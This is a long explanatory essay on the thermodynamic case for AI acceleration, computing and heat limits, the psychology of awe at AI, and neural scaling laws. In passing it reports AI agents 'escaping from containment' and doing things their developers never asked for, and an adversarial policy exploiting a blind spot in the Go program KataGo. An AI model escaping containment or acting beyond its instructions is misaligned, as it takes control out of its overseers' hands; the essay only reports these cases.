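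The LessWrong essay tests the idea on a tree, enclosed with its soil by a barrier that lets only radiation through. Sunlight supplies the energy, and the surroundings keep the temperature near 20°C. The leaves turn some sunlight into sugar, the tree slowly burns the sugar, and nearly all the energy ends up as heat. Without the tree, the sunlight would produce the same heat by warming the soil directly. A square metre that absorbs 1,000 watts at 20°C (293 kelvin) adds about 1,000 ÷ 293, or 3.4, joules per kelvin to the entropy of its surroundings every second, whether the surface is leaf or mud. Rotted wood is also nearer equilibrium than a living tree. The essay concludes that nothing in the equation protects the tree, which in the long run will die with no room for its offspring.

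One reader commenting on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* objected that a tree does dissipate more than bare ground. The critic replied that this depends on details such as soil colour, and that a very dark solar panel running a heater might dissipate more than either. A freshly laid car park reflects only about 5 per cent of sunlight, so by this measure it dissipates more than most woodland.

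The same reader caught a mistake. A healthy seed in good soil nearly always grows, but the critic had argued that a seed should be more likely to rot than to grow, because rotting would be simpler to reverse. Educated guesses about the terms can therefore go badly wrong, and nobody can calculate the terms for anything as complicated as a seed. This undermines Beff's confidence about civilisations much more than the critic's case about the tree.

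The comparison comes out much the same for the whole Earth. Light arrives from the Sun at about 6,000 kelvin and leaves as infrared radiation at about 288 kelvin. Plants, animals and solar-powered factories can use the energy on its way through, but they barely change the total dissipation. Mercury has 0.38 times Earth's radius and receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre, so it receives between two thirds and one and a half times as much sunlight in total, yet it has no life. This comparison is looser than the one with the tree, because the equation ranks possible outcomes for one system, not two different planets. It does show that plentiful dissipation is not enough for life and that the chemistry must also be right.

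Another reader offered the best defence of the theory, using the example of a box drawn around a patch of air 100 metres above the ground. Sunlight passes through this box almost unused, so anything that formed there and caught the light would have an advantage in that box, even if the ground below would have absorbed the light anyway. Some boxes of this kind surely exist, and life may have begun in one. But an advantage that depends on where someone draws the box can't support a prediction about the universe.

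### Does the universe want more intelligence?

England's result applies only to systems with an outside source of energy, and as far as anyone knows the universe has none. It can only use up the free energy it already contains. Most parts of the universe do receive energy from elsewhere, so Beff could limit his claim to planets and galaxies, but then he could no longer appeal to a direction for the universe as a whole.

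Even if physics favoured producing entropy, it would favour black holes over life, which contributes little by comparison, and intelligence might reduce the total. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's 1964 scale ranks civilisations by whether they command the energy of a planet (type I), a star (type II) or a galaxy (type III). The LessWrong critic imagines a type III civilisation that steers apart two black holes, each three times as heavy as the Sun, to save an inhabited system from their merger. The critic estimates that this would prevent more entropy than the civilisation could produce in three trillion years. A rough check, taking the galaxy's output as 10³⁷ watts, gives closer to 200 billion years, which supports the same conclusion.

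The second premise, that intelligence captures more energy, fits human history. Buchanan (2015), in *Dissipate to replicate*, observes that societies have always ended up using more energy overall, even as they used it more efficiently. He leaves open whether this follows from a general principle of thermodynamics ("Who knows"). But intelligence isn't the only way to capture energy. Plants and algae, which have no brains, store solar energy in their tissues at a rate of well over 100 trillion watts, at least five times the rate at which humanity uses energy.

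Another gap in the argument is that thermodynamics can show which way a process will go without showing how long it will take. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite at room temperature, yet diamonds do not noticeably turn into graphite. A log releases the same heat whether it burns in an hour or rots over twenty years. This gap matters especially for accelerationists because their claim is about speed, and even someone certain that intelligence would one day fill the galaxy would need another reason to want it sooner.

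The weakest step in the argument is from what nature tends to do to what people should do. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts alone can't establish what ought to happen without a value judgment. A reader of Beff's newsletter illustrated this with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Similarly, a large share of children died of natural causes before modern medicine, but nobody thinks parents should have helped bring about those deaths.

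The critic also argues that if the tendency were as strong as gravity, it would not need anyone's help, and nobody could resist it. If people can resist it, they have a choice, and the tendency's existence is not a reason to choose either way.

Beff's counter-arguments are mostly about survival. He thinks that a civilisation which tries to stay as it is will fail, that adaptable rivals will overtake it, and that growth must eventually leave the solar system because most free energy lies outside it. He also argues that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared its successors. The survival argument is respectable, but it starts from the wish to survive, which is a human value, and relies on evidence about how civilisations rise and fall, so thermodynamics adds little support. Humans are naturally glad that evolution replaced their ancestors, but people asked to welcome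 their own replacement are in the ancestors' position.

Beff also writes of turning free energy into "utility", but the physics describes free energy turning into heat. Calling the result "utility" adds a value judgement that the physics doesn't contain. One commenter on the LessWrong essay compared praising a civilisation for the energy it uses to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write.

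### How much energy must a computation use?

Physics does set firm limits on computing, and Rolf Landauer worked out the best known of them in 1961. A bit is a single choice between 0 and 1. Erasing it means ending with a 0 whichever it was before, so two possible states become one and the bit's entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, in the form of heat:

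E = kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit floating-point operations a second on roughly 1,000 watts. That works out to 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 150 million times Landauer's figure.

That comparison overstates the room for improvement, because one floating-point operation involves many bits. A 16-bit number in one common format has 11 significant binary digits. Long multiplication of two such numbers takes 11 × 11, or 121, one-digit products and about 110 one-digit additions, each of which needs around five logic gates. The chip must also handle the exponents and round the answer. A reasonable estimate of the total is about 1,000 gate operations, and nearly all of them discard information, because an ordinary gate takes in two bits and puts out one. The minimum is therefore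 nearer 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the B200 uses about 150,000 times that. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would take around 34 years to close the gap.

Present chip technology will reach its efficiency limit sooner. Its transistors need enough energy to switch reliably despite random thermal noise, charging and discharging its wires takes more energy, and some current always leaks. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up these energy uses in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (CMOS is the design that nearly all chips use). Their central estimate was that chips could become about 200 times more efficient than they were then. If efficiency doubles every two years, chips will reach that limit after about 15 years, in the late 2030s.

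Neither figure caps what a computer can achieve. Landauer's bound applies to erasing bits, so a machine that computed reversibly, keeping enough information to undo each step, could in principle go below it. Nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips. Better software can also get more from each operation. Cooling the chips doesn't help on Earth, because refrigeration uses at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves.

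### How much heat can the Earth take?

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, including all the energy that goes into a chip. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so this direct heating is tiny today (the warming from greenhouse gases is separate and much larger). It would not stay tiny if energy use grew steadily. The Earth radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, which averages 288 kelvin, so about 1.4 per cent more incoming energy would warm it by one degree.

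| Human energy use | Multiple of today's | Direct warming | Years away at 1% growth | Years away at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts | 85 | 1°C | 450 | 220 |
| 10¹⁶ watts | 500 | 6°C | 620 | 310 |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts | 6,100 | 54°C | 880 | 440 |

The real warming would be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Using fuller models of planets like Earth, the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam found that growth in energy use of about 1 per cent a year would make one uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, since the sunlight would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, but they can't supply more energy than arrives as sunlight.

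The middle row shows a difficulty with treating the Kardashev scale as a ladder to climb. In Carl Sagan's version, type I begins at 10¹⁶ watts, and humanity is at about 0.73. A civilisation that reached type I by burning nuclear fuel on its own planet would heat that planet by six degrees.

Moving outwards, as Beff proposes, would avoid overheating the Earth, but it would only postpone the end of exponential growth. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, humanity would need the entire energy output of the Milky Way in about 2,800 years. The galaxy is some 100,000 light years across, so even at the speed of light nobody could reach most of it in time.

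The world could reach the heat limit sooner if AI's energy use grew much faster than 2 per cent a year. If it started at 100 gigawatts and doubled every year, it would reach the first row of the table in 14 years. But that would require about 85 times the world's present energy supply, and builders would run short of turbines, chips or money long before heat became the main difficulty.

Physical limits leave an enormous amount of room for AI to grow this decade. The power in the first row of the table would run 1.7 million data centres of one gigawatt each, and with chips a hundred times more efficient, they could do 170 million times as much computing as one such centre does today. An optimist can fairly say that no law of physics will stop AI by 2030, but a sceptic who accepts all these figures can still expect progress to stall by then, because people might not find the money to build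 that much computing capacity, or a model with vastly more compute might not be vastly more capable.

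## Why does AI inspire awe, and what does awe do to judgement?

Physics still allows more computing than anyone can picture, and things too large to picture often inspire awe. In *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion* (2003), the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt proposed that awe has two ingredients. The first is vastness, which means meeting something much larger than oneself or one's ordinary experience. It can be physically large, like a canyon, or large in another way, like a theory that explains half of physics. The second is a need for accommodation, which means changing one's ideas because a new experience doesn't fit them. For example, a toddler who calls every four-legged animal a dog eventually has to change her ideas when she meets a horse.

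Vastness alone, or the need to change one's ideas alone, produces a different feeling from awe. A friend who jumps out of a cupboard causes surprise, which requires a quick change of ideas but nothing vast. A dock worker who sees enormous ships every morning needs no new ideas to make sense of them. Keltner and Haidt also suggested that awe can enlighten people who manage to change their ideas and terrify people who fail to. That may be one reason two people can watch the same AI demonstration and come away with opposite feelings.

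Philosophers had described this mixture of pleasure and fear much earlier, calling it the sublime. Edmund Burke argued in 1757 that its source is terror, and that danger can delight people only from a safe distance. He thought obscurity strengthens the effect because people fear most what they can't see clearly. Immanuel Kant, writing in 1790, distinguished things too large for the imagination to take in from things powerful enough to destroy the person watching, such as a storm at sea. He thought both could please because they remind people that they can reason about infinity and choose how to act, which nature cannot do.

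Kant's explanation doesn't fit AI well. A mathematician who learns that a machine has solved her problem overnight can't console herself with the power of human reason, because the machine outperformed her at reasoning. Burke's account fits better, since even AI developers can't see clearly how their systems work. His point about distance also applies. Someone who admires AI while their job is secure may feel differently once AI threatens it.

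### From suspension bridges to AlphaGo

*American Technological Sublime* (1994), by the historian David Nye, traces awe from nature to railways, bridges, skyscrapers, the atomic bomb and the Moon rockets. A waterfall makes everyone feel equally small, but Nye observed that a great machine divides its audience into people who understand and control it and people who don't. He also found that awe fades. Commuters stop looking at the bridge they cross each morning, and engineers have to build something bigger to impress them again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes the same fading in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), writing that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes" (the minimum customers expect).

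Morgan Ames applied Nye's idea to software in *Deconstructing the algorithmic sublime* (2018). She objects that writers often treat algorithms as all-powerful and impossible to understand, and would prefer them to study the particular people and organisations that write and run the algorithms. If a bank's algorithm refuses a loan, for example, the reason may simply be a cut-off score that a manager picked.

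In *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford observed that people who talk about deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, often make two claims at once. One is that the systems are enchanted, meaning that they work like magic and science can't yet explain them. The other is that they are deterministic, meaning that they reliably find real patterns, even in something as private as a person's emotions. Together these claims protect whoever builds and sells the systems from blame for results nobody can explain, and from challenges to results that are supposedly reliable.

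AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, shows how such talk arises and what it leaves out. They played five games in Seoul in March 2016. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where hardly any professional would have put one, and commentators at first suspected a mistake. The European champion Fan Hui called the move beautiful. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one. Both of Keltner and Haidt's ingredients were present, because Go players had accumulated wisdom over thousands of years and a single move suggested that some of it was wrong.

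The move was less mysterious than it looked, because DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, could explain how the program came to choose it, though not in the terms a Go teacher would use. One part of AlphaGo had learned from human games to predict what a person would play, and it put the chance of a person playing this move at about one in 10,000. Other parts searched ahead and judged positions using what the program had learned by playing itself, and they rated the move highly.

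The move that inspired awe also gave spectators no reason to expect the weaknesses later found in Go programs. In the fourth game Lee played a move to which AlphaGo had assigned an equally low probability, and the program then played badly and lost. Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that they had trained an attacker that beat KataGo, another superhuman program, in more than 97 per cent of games. The attacker was generally poor at Go, but it exploited a blind spot in KataGo, and people could learn the trick.

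Popular writers still combine the language of magic with certainty, though the certainty is now often about history. In *The Dawn of Magic*, Pueyo compares communication to spells and says that people broke through its limits when "we made sand think". He presents AI as the latest step in an accelerating growth of information that began with DNA, and concludes that it could not have happened otherwise. But a writer who picks the milestones afterwards can make almost any history look inevitable.

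### Does AI seem more magical to people who know less about it?

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were usually keener to use it. The researchers had first asked 432 people, in four surveys, who they expected to be keenest, and about two thirds said those who understand AI best. All 36 executives they questioned at a large European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

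AI can now do things that seem to require human qualities, such as predicting how funny a joke is. One explanation for the awe this inspires is that some people don't know a model can do it by matching patterns, without a sense of humour. On this account, people who know this are not especially moved, while those who don't find the performance magical, and their awe makes them more willing to use AI.

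In a comparison of 27 countries, those with less AI expertise were more open to AI. Undergraduates who did worse on a 25-question test of AI knowledge were more willing to use AI for their assignments. In another study, AI knowledge helped predict how much people said they had used AI over the past six months, even after the researchers allowed for general knowledge and attitudes to technology. The fifth study measured awe directly, and its results fitted the whole chain from low AI knowledge, through awe, to openness to AI. beSpacific's *Why Understanding AI Doesn't Necessarily Lead People to Embrace It* adds that the studies after the first involved thousands of Americans, including online samples chosen to resemble the US population.

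The seventh study is the most informative because the researchers varied the kind of task, asking one group about tasks that seem to need human qualities and another about tasks that don't. People who knew less about AI were again keener to hand over tasks in the first group, while people who knew more were keener in the second. This counts against the idea that people who know less about AI like it whatever it does.

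But Tully and colleagues varied the tasks without varying how much participants knew about AI. A stronger test would be to teach some participants how AI works and see whether their awe declined. Without that test, the results may reflect something other than low knowledge. Students who know little about AI may also be weaker students who need more help. The 27 countries compared differ in wealth and age as well as expertise, so that comparison is suggestive at best. The researchers submitted their paper in May 2024, so they studied reactions to much weaker systems than those of late 2026.

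In these studies, the participants who knew least about AI, and found it most magical, rated its abilities lower than other participants did. They also thought it less ethical and feared it more. Burke described a similar mixture of awe and fear. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns marketers that stressing the magic of AI may lead customers to overestimate it. That could happen, but these studies don't show it. They suggest that awe makes people more willing to use AI without making them think it more capable.

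### What awe does to reasoning

Two older sets of experiments tested how awe affects reasoning in general, and they suggest different conclusions. Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham's *Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection* (2014) compared people who watched awe-inspiring nature films with people who watched something else. Awe increased belief in supernatural forces. It also made people more likely to think that a person had composed strings of digits that were random. Valdesolo and Graham traced both effects to a dislike of uncertainty. Awe leaves people unsure what is going on, and they can resolve that uncertainty by supposing that somebody meant it to happen.

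Vladas Griskevicius, Michelle Shiota and Samantha Neufeld found a more favourable effect of awe in *Influence of Different Positive Emotions on Persuasion Processing* (2010). Enthusiasm and amusement made people more likely to be persuaded by weak arguments, but awe made them less likely to be. The two results are compatible, since a person in awe of a chatbot might see through a poor sales pitch for it and still believe that it has a mind.

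Jack Clark's 2025 speech shows how hard it is to tell whether such a belief is a mistake. He recalls seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, the light is on and the creatures are real. A psychologist could call this the error that Valdesolo and Graham found, in which awe makes people see a mind where there is none. But the random digits in their experiments had no intentions, while AI agents do pursue tasks and sometimes do things their developers never asked for. The experiments are a reason to be careful about seeing too much intention in AI, but they can't establish how much there is.

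The evidence is thinnest on whether awe at AI changes people's forecasts of its progress. Watching a film of mountains is very different from watching a machine do one's job, and judging whether digits are random is very different from estimating what AI will do by 2030. A direct test would show one group an astonishing demonstration and another group a dull one by the same model, give both groups the same benchmark results, and compare their forecasts. If the astonished group expected faster progress, awe would be raising their forecasts beyond what the evidence justified.

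### Awe among people who know the subject

Many of the people who build AI feel great awe at it, so awe can't come only from ignorance. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, both celebrated the technology and warned against it within about a year. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, The Atlantic, 2023) reports that he led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party, and later burned a wooden effigy representing an AI with the wrong goals at a retreat for the company's leaders.

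Altman writes in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity is "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole beyond which nothing can return, though he expects the change to feel manageable. Dario Amodei is warier of such language. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he pictures "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but he dislikes AI company leaders talking like prophets and calls it dangerous to see technological goals "in essentially religious terms". He still expects many people to weep as disease and poverty retreat, though they would be moved by what AI does for people, whereas Sutskever's chant was about the machine itself.

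These men run or ran companies that profit from excitement, so the reactions of mathematicians are more useful evidence. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thought it very likely that the technology was "bigger than the computer". Models had just solved more than half of a set of research problems. Later that year, an OpenAI model settled a question about quantum games that Henry Yuen had worked on as a student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the paper reporting the result buries its best ideas, which would normally make him suspicious. He adds that a computer-checked proof gives him no understanding, and that he is "in awe".

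The strongest reactions followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In his announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he guided the work to the right setting, "and then Claude began to leave me in awe". He calls the result a dawn of something far greater across science.

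Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, recorded his changing reactions to AI. In *My Christmas gift* (2025), he was mildly melancholy that younger teachers had animation tools, some of them AI, that made his blackboard look like an "ox-drawn plow". By 8 November 2026, AI had proved a conjecture that bears his name. He titled his post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) and explained that too many old problems were falling for him to write about each one. This looks like Nye's fading, but it didn't last. On 25 November, after a claimed proof about the speed of matrix multiplication, he published *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) because he felt his earlier posts had failed to convey the scale of what was happening. He had never expected a proof of that kind to be much easier than settling P versus NP,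 the most famous open problem in his field.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) describes telling his nine-year-old son about the Riemann proof. The boy replied that he wasn't even surprised any more. Aaronson wonders whether only people who grew up when humans alone did mathematics can be surprised. The boy had fewer old ideas to change, so in Keltner and Haidt's terms he had less to accommodate.

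This also explains how Tully and colleagues could find awe among people who know little about AI when some of the best-informed people are awestruck too. Ignorance of how a machine works can cause awe, and so can knowledge of how hard its task was. Climbers, for example, may be more awed by a great climb than people who have never climbed. A member of the public who marvels that a chatbot can tell jokes has learned little about its limits. Aaronson's shock is more informative, because he had spent decades learning which problems are hard to solve.

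Even an expert's sense of vastness can rest on something temporary. Alpöge's proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. It looked like a perfect case of enchanted determinism, since machines could certify the result and no human could follow it. Within a week, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, as most of it was padding. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that leading mathematicians were starting to understand the argument. The proof was still an achievement, but it had lost most of the length that had helped make it seem superhuman.

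### Prophets, salesmen and utopians

Critics compare all this to religion, and there are real similarities, including a chant, a burned effigy and belief in a coming event that will divide history in two. The comparison is a useful warning about groups in which members win approval by believing more strongly than their neighbours. But it is a weak argument against a forecast, because people also use religious language about real events, as they did about the first atomic explosion.

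A more practical criticism is that awe helps companies sell their products. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel argued in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) that it can do this even when it takes the form of fear. He coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts but treats them as threats instead of promises. A warning that a product could take over the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

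The Riemann announcement is open to the charge because it came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and Defector hints at a connection. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that the shares were sliding that morning, and that Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but rejected the cynical explanation. Outsiders can't know his motives, but they don't need to know them to judge the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran the code through several proof-checkers the next day and found every step valid. His motives matter much more when he talks of a dawn across science, because no proof-checker can test that claim.

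The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* collects comments from mathematicians who accepted the result but objected to the celebration. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof didn't answer it. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Both want understanding, and awe is by definition a response to something we don't yet understand.

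The most ambitious critique is *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share members and donors, and many of their followers hope technology will give humanity, or its successors, a vast and splendid future. Gebru and Torres trace the movements back through transhumanism, the project of improving human biology, to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century. They argue that this inheritance, more than any practical need, explains why companies are racing to build AGI, and that the promise of utopia distracts attention from the workers and minorities whom AI harms today.

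Their history explains a lot about who funded and joined the field. For example, Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. But the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for divine harmonies in the heavens, and his laws of planetary motion are still correct. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh also complained, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), that the label lumps together people with very different politics. These people often oppose each other on the pace of AI. Many effective altruists want to slow it down, and the founders of e/acc chose their name partly to mock them.

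Gebru and Torres have a better argument, which doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers test a product against a list of things it should do. A bridge must carry a certain load, and a drug must treat a certain disease. A system meant to do everything has no such list, so nobody can finish testing it. Gebru and Torres would have developers build systems with defined purposes instead. Awe makes their argument more pressing, because people marvel at a machine for being able to do anything, and that same breadth prevents anyone from testing it fully.

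### When is awe a good guide?

Awe is useful evidence if a person seldom feels it about things that turn out to be empty. Suppose one in ten striking AI announcements is a real breakthrough, and a casual reader feels awe at 90% of the breakthroughs and 30% of the rest. Out of 100 announcements, she feels awe at 9 breakthroughs and 27 others, so she is right a quarter of the time. An expert who feels awe at the same share of breakthroughs but at only one in thirty of the rest feels it at 9 breakthroughs and 3 others, so she is right three quarters of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why a history of resisting false alarms matters more than the strength of the feeling.

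Aaronson's record in his own field looks good by this standard. On the day of the Riemann announcement he bet that the proof would stand, while noting that faults in Lean could let an AI "prove" something false. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is full of dread and admiration over another proof, this one of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Yet when a colleague asked how much it had changed his confidence in P ≠ NP itself, he said it had risen from 95 to 96 per cent. He had earlier lowered it from 97 per cent after AI systems refuted a related conjecture. Despite his strong emotions, he was still changing his estimates by only a point or two at a time. He was less measured about people who deny that AI could have solved such problems, whom the same post calls "morons", though he said he would listen to experts who found a technical fault.

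His claims are less certain when he moves from mathematics to the wider world. According to Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026), he wrote that the week felt as he had always imagined the start of a singularity, and hoped that it would be one only for hard mathematical problems. Understanding AI suggests that this could happen, and that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. Awe encourages people to skip the question of how far an ability extends, because they easily transfer their feeling about one extraordinary performance to the system as a whole, even though AlphaGo was extraordinary and could only play Go.

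Aaronson also reported, from sources he considered reliable, that AI laboratories were holding back one or more "bombshells" on encryption. He admitted that he hadn't seen the details and didn't guess which systems might be at risk. The headline in Freedom Bunker went further, claiming that the results could shatter encryption worldwide. Soon afterwards, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*, American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, and they and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The statements don't confirm everything in the headline, but they suggest that the alarm had a real basis.

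Aaronson's best defence of awe, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), is an argument about consistency. He recalls sceptical computer scientists saying twenty years ago that if AI were ever going to become dangerous, people would first see agents escaping from containment and machines solving the great open problems of mathematics, and that would be the time to panic. Both things have now happened, so he thinks those sceptics should be alarmed. He accuses them of a shell game in which each new feat becomes unimpressive as soon as a machine achieves it.

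The argument works against anyone who really made such a promise. But Aaronson is relying on his memory of what colleagues would have said, and people can agree on a warning sign and still be wrong about what it means. Chess was once such a sign, and not much else followed when a machine beat the world champion in 1997. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, offers a reason to think mathematics is different. In the posts that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything a computer can test, including making AI better at making AI. Whether his worry is justified depends on whether he is right about those methods, regardless of whether anyone felt awe.

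Awe can lead people to caution as easily as to enthusiasm. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson mocks a group of mathematicians for condemning OpenAI's release of hundreds of proofs, but he also wants his profession to press AI companies to pace their work and prevent a catastrophe. Awe has also made him think about smaller things. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (2026) and the posts around it, he describes teaching theoretical computer science to 11- and 12-year-olds at a summer camp, with paper, pencils and protractors. When he told his wife that clever people expected the known world to end within 18 months, she answered that the couple should still fix the leak in their house. He also asks whether he would even want a solution to P versus NP if it meant the end of mathematics as something people do and pass on.

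In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (2026), the programmer George Hotz (geohot) writes that new models have begun to beat him at kinds of programming in which he used to be better. This has made him take AI safety more seriously, and he would support a pause if one could happen by magic. But he opposes the pauses he thinks governments or companies would actually impose, because he expects them to concentrate power, and he fears powerful people more than he fears nature. Aaronson feels much the same awe and wants the companies held back. The two disagree about whom to trust with the power to slow AI development, and their awe can't settle that disagreement.

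## What do scaling laws predict, and do they contain a ceiling?

AI developers who say they see no limit ahead are mostly relying on scaling laws. To find such a law, researchers train many models of different sizes and measure each one's error in predicting text, called its loss. They then fit a formula that relates loss to model size, training data or compute.

The belief behind the scaling-law formulas came before them. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Chess programmers who tried to encode good play lost to Deep Blue, which searched enormous numbers of positions. Speech researchers who encoded their knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods. Sutton found the lesson bitter because adding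 human insights usually helped at first and pleased the researchers, but held back progress in the long run.

He attributed the lesson to the falling price of computing, so it depends on that trend. He also doubts that the lesson favours today's language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that these models rely on human writing when they should learn from their own experience, and that systems that do so may overtake them.

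In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, as long as model size and data grew in step. Each doubling of compute reduced the loss by about 3.4 per cent (2^(−0.05) ≈ 0.966). Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, or a factor of more than ten million.

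The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that the same recipe, scaled up far enough, would lead to general intelligence. In Branwen's account, a model that predicts text first learns simple patterns such as spelling and common phrases. After that, it can reduce its error further only by learning facts, and then by learning to reason. This was a bet, because Kaplan's formula doesn't predict which abilities a model gains as its error falls.

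### The formula and what it costs to follow it

Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version of the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token (a word or a fragment of one). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited size and data. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited data. A and B set how large those errors are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

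Two years later, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit using data points recovered from one of DeepMind's charts. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), they reported that the published values fitted those points poorly and that the stated margins of error were far too narrow. Margins that small would have needed more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

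| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 91 times | 49 times |

DeepMind's model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, illustrates the calculation behind the last row. With the corrected values, the size term of its loss is 0.082 and the data term is 0.075, so the reducible part is 0.157. Halving the size term takes 2^(1/0.348), or 7.3, times as many parameters. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.366), or 6.7, times as much data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so halving both terms requires 7.3 × 6.7, or about 49, times as much compute.

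| | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| Halved once | 510 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.078 | 1.896 |
| Halved twice | 3.8 trillion | 62 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 0.039 | 1.856 |
| Halved three times | 28 trillion | 410 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁸ | 0.020 | 1.837 |

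The formula also explains why DeepMind built Chinchilla. Its earlier model, Gopher, used nearly as much compute but had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens. Gopher's size term is 0.050 and its data term is 0.132, so most of its avoidable error came from too little training data. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and beat Gopher on nearly every test. Developers had been following the 2020 paper's advice to use most of any extra compute to make models larger, so a scaling law can describe a trend well and still lead engineers to waste a lot of money.

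### One curve, two readings

Optimists are impressed that the curve has kept its shape. Engineers can train small models, extend the curve, and estimate how good a large one will be before they pay to train it. In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI described accurately predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Few technologies allow forecasts across such a range, and the data showed no sign that improvement would suddenly stop.

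In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that the same curve shows very poor returns on compute. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Charts of scaling laws tend to obscure this because their horizontal axis is logarithmic. One centimetre to the right might mean going from $1 million to $10 million, and the next from $10 million to $100 million.

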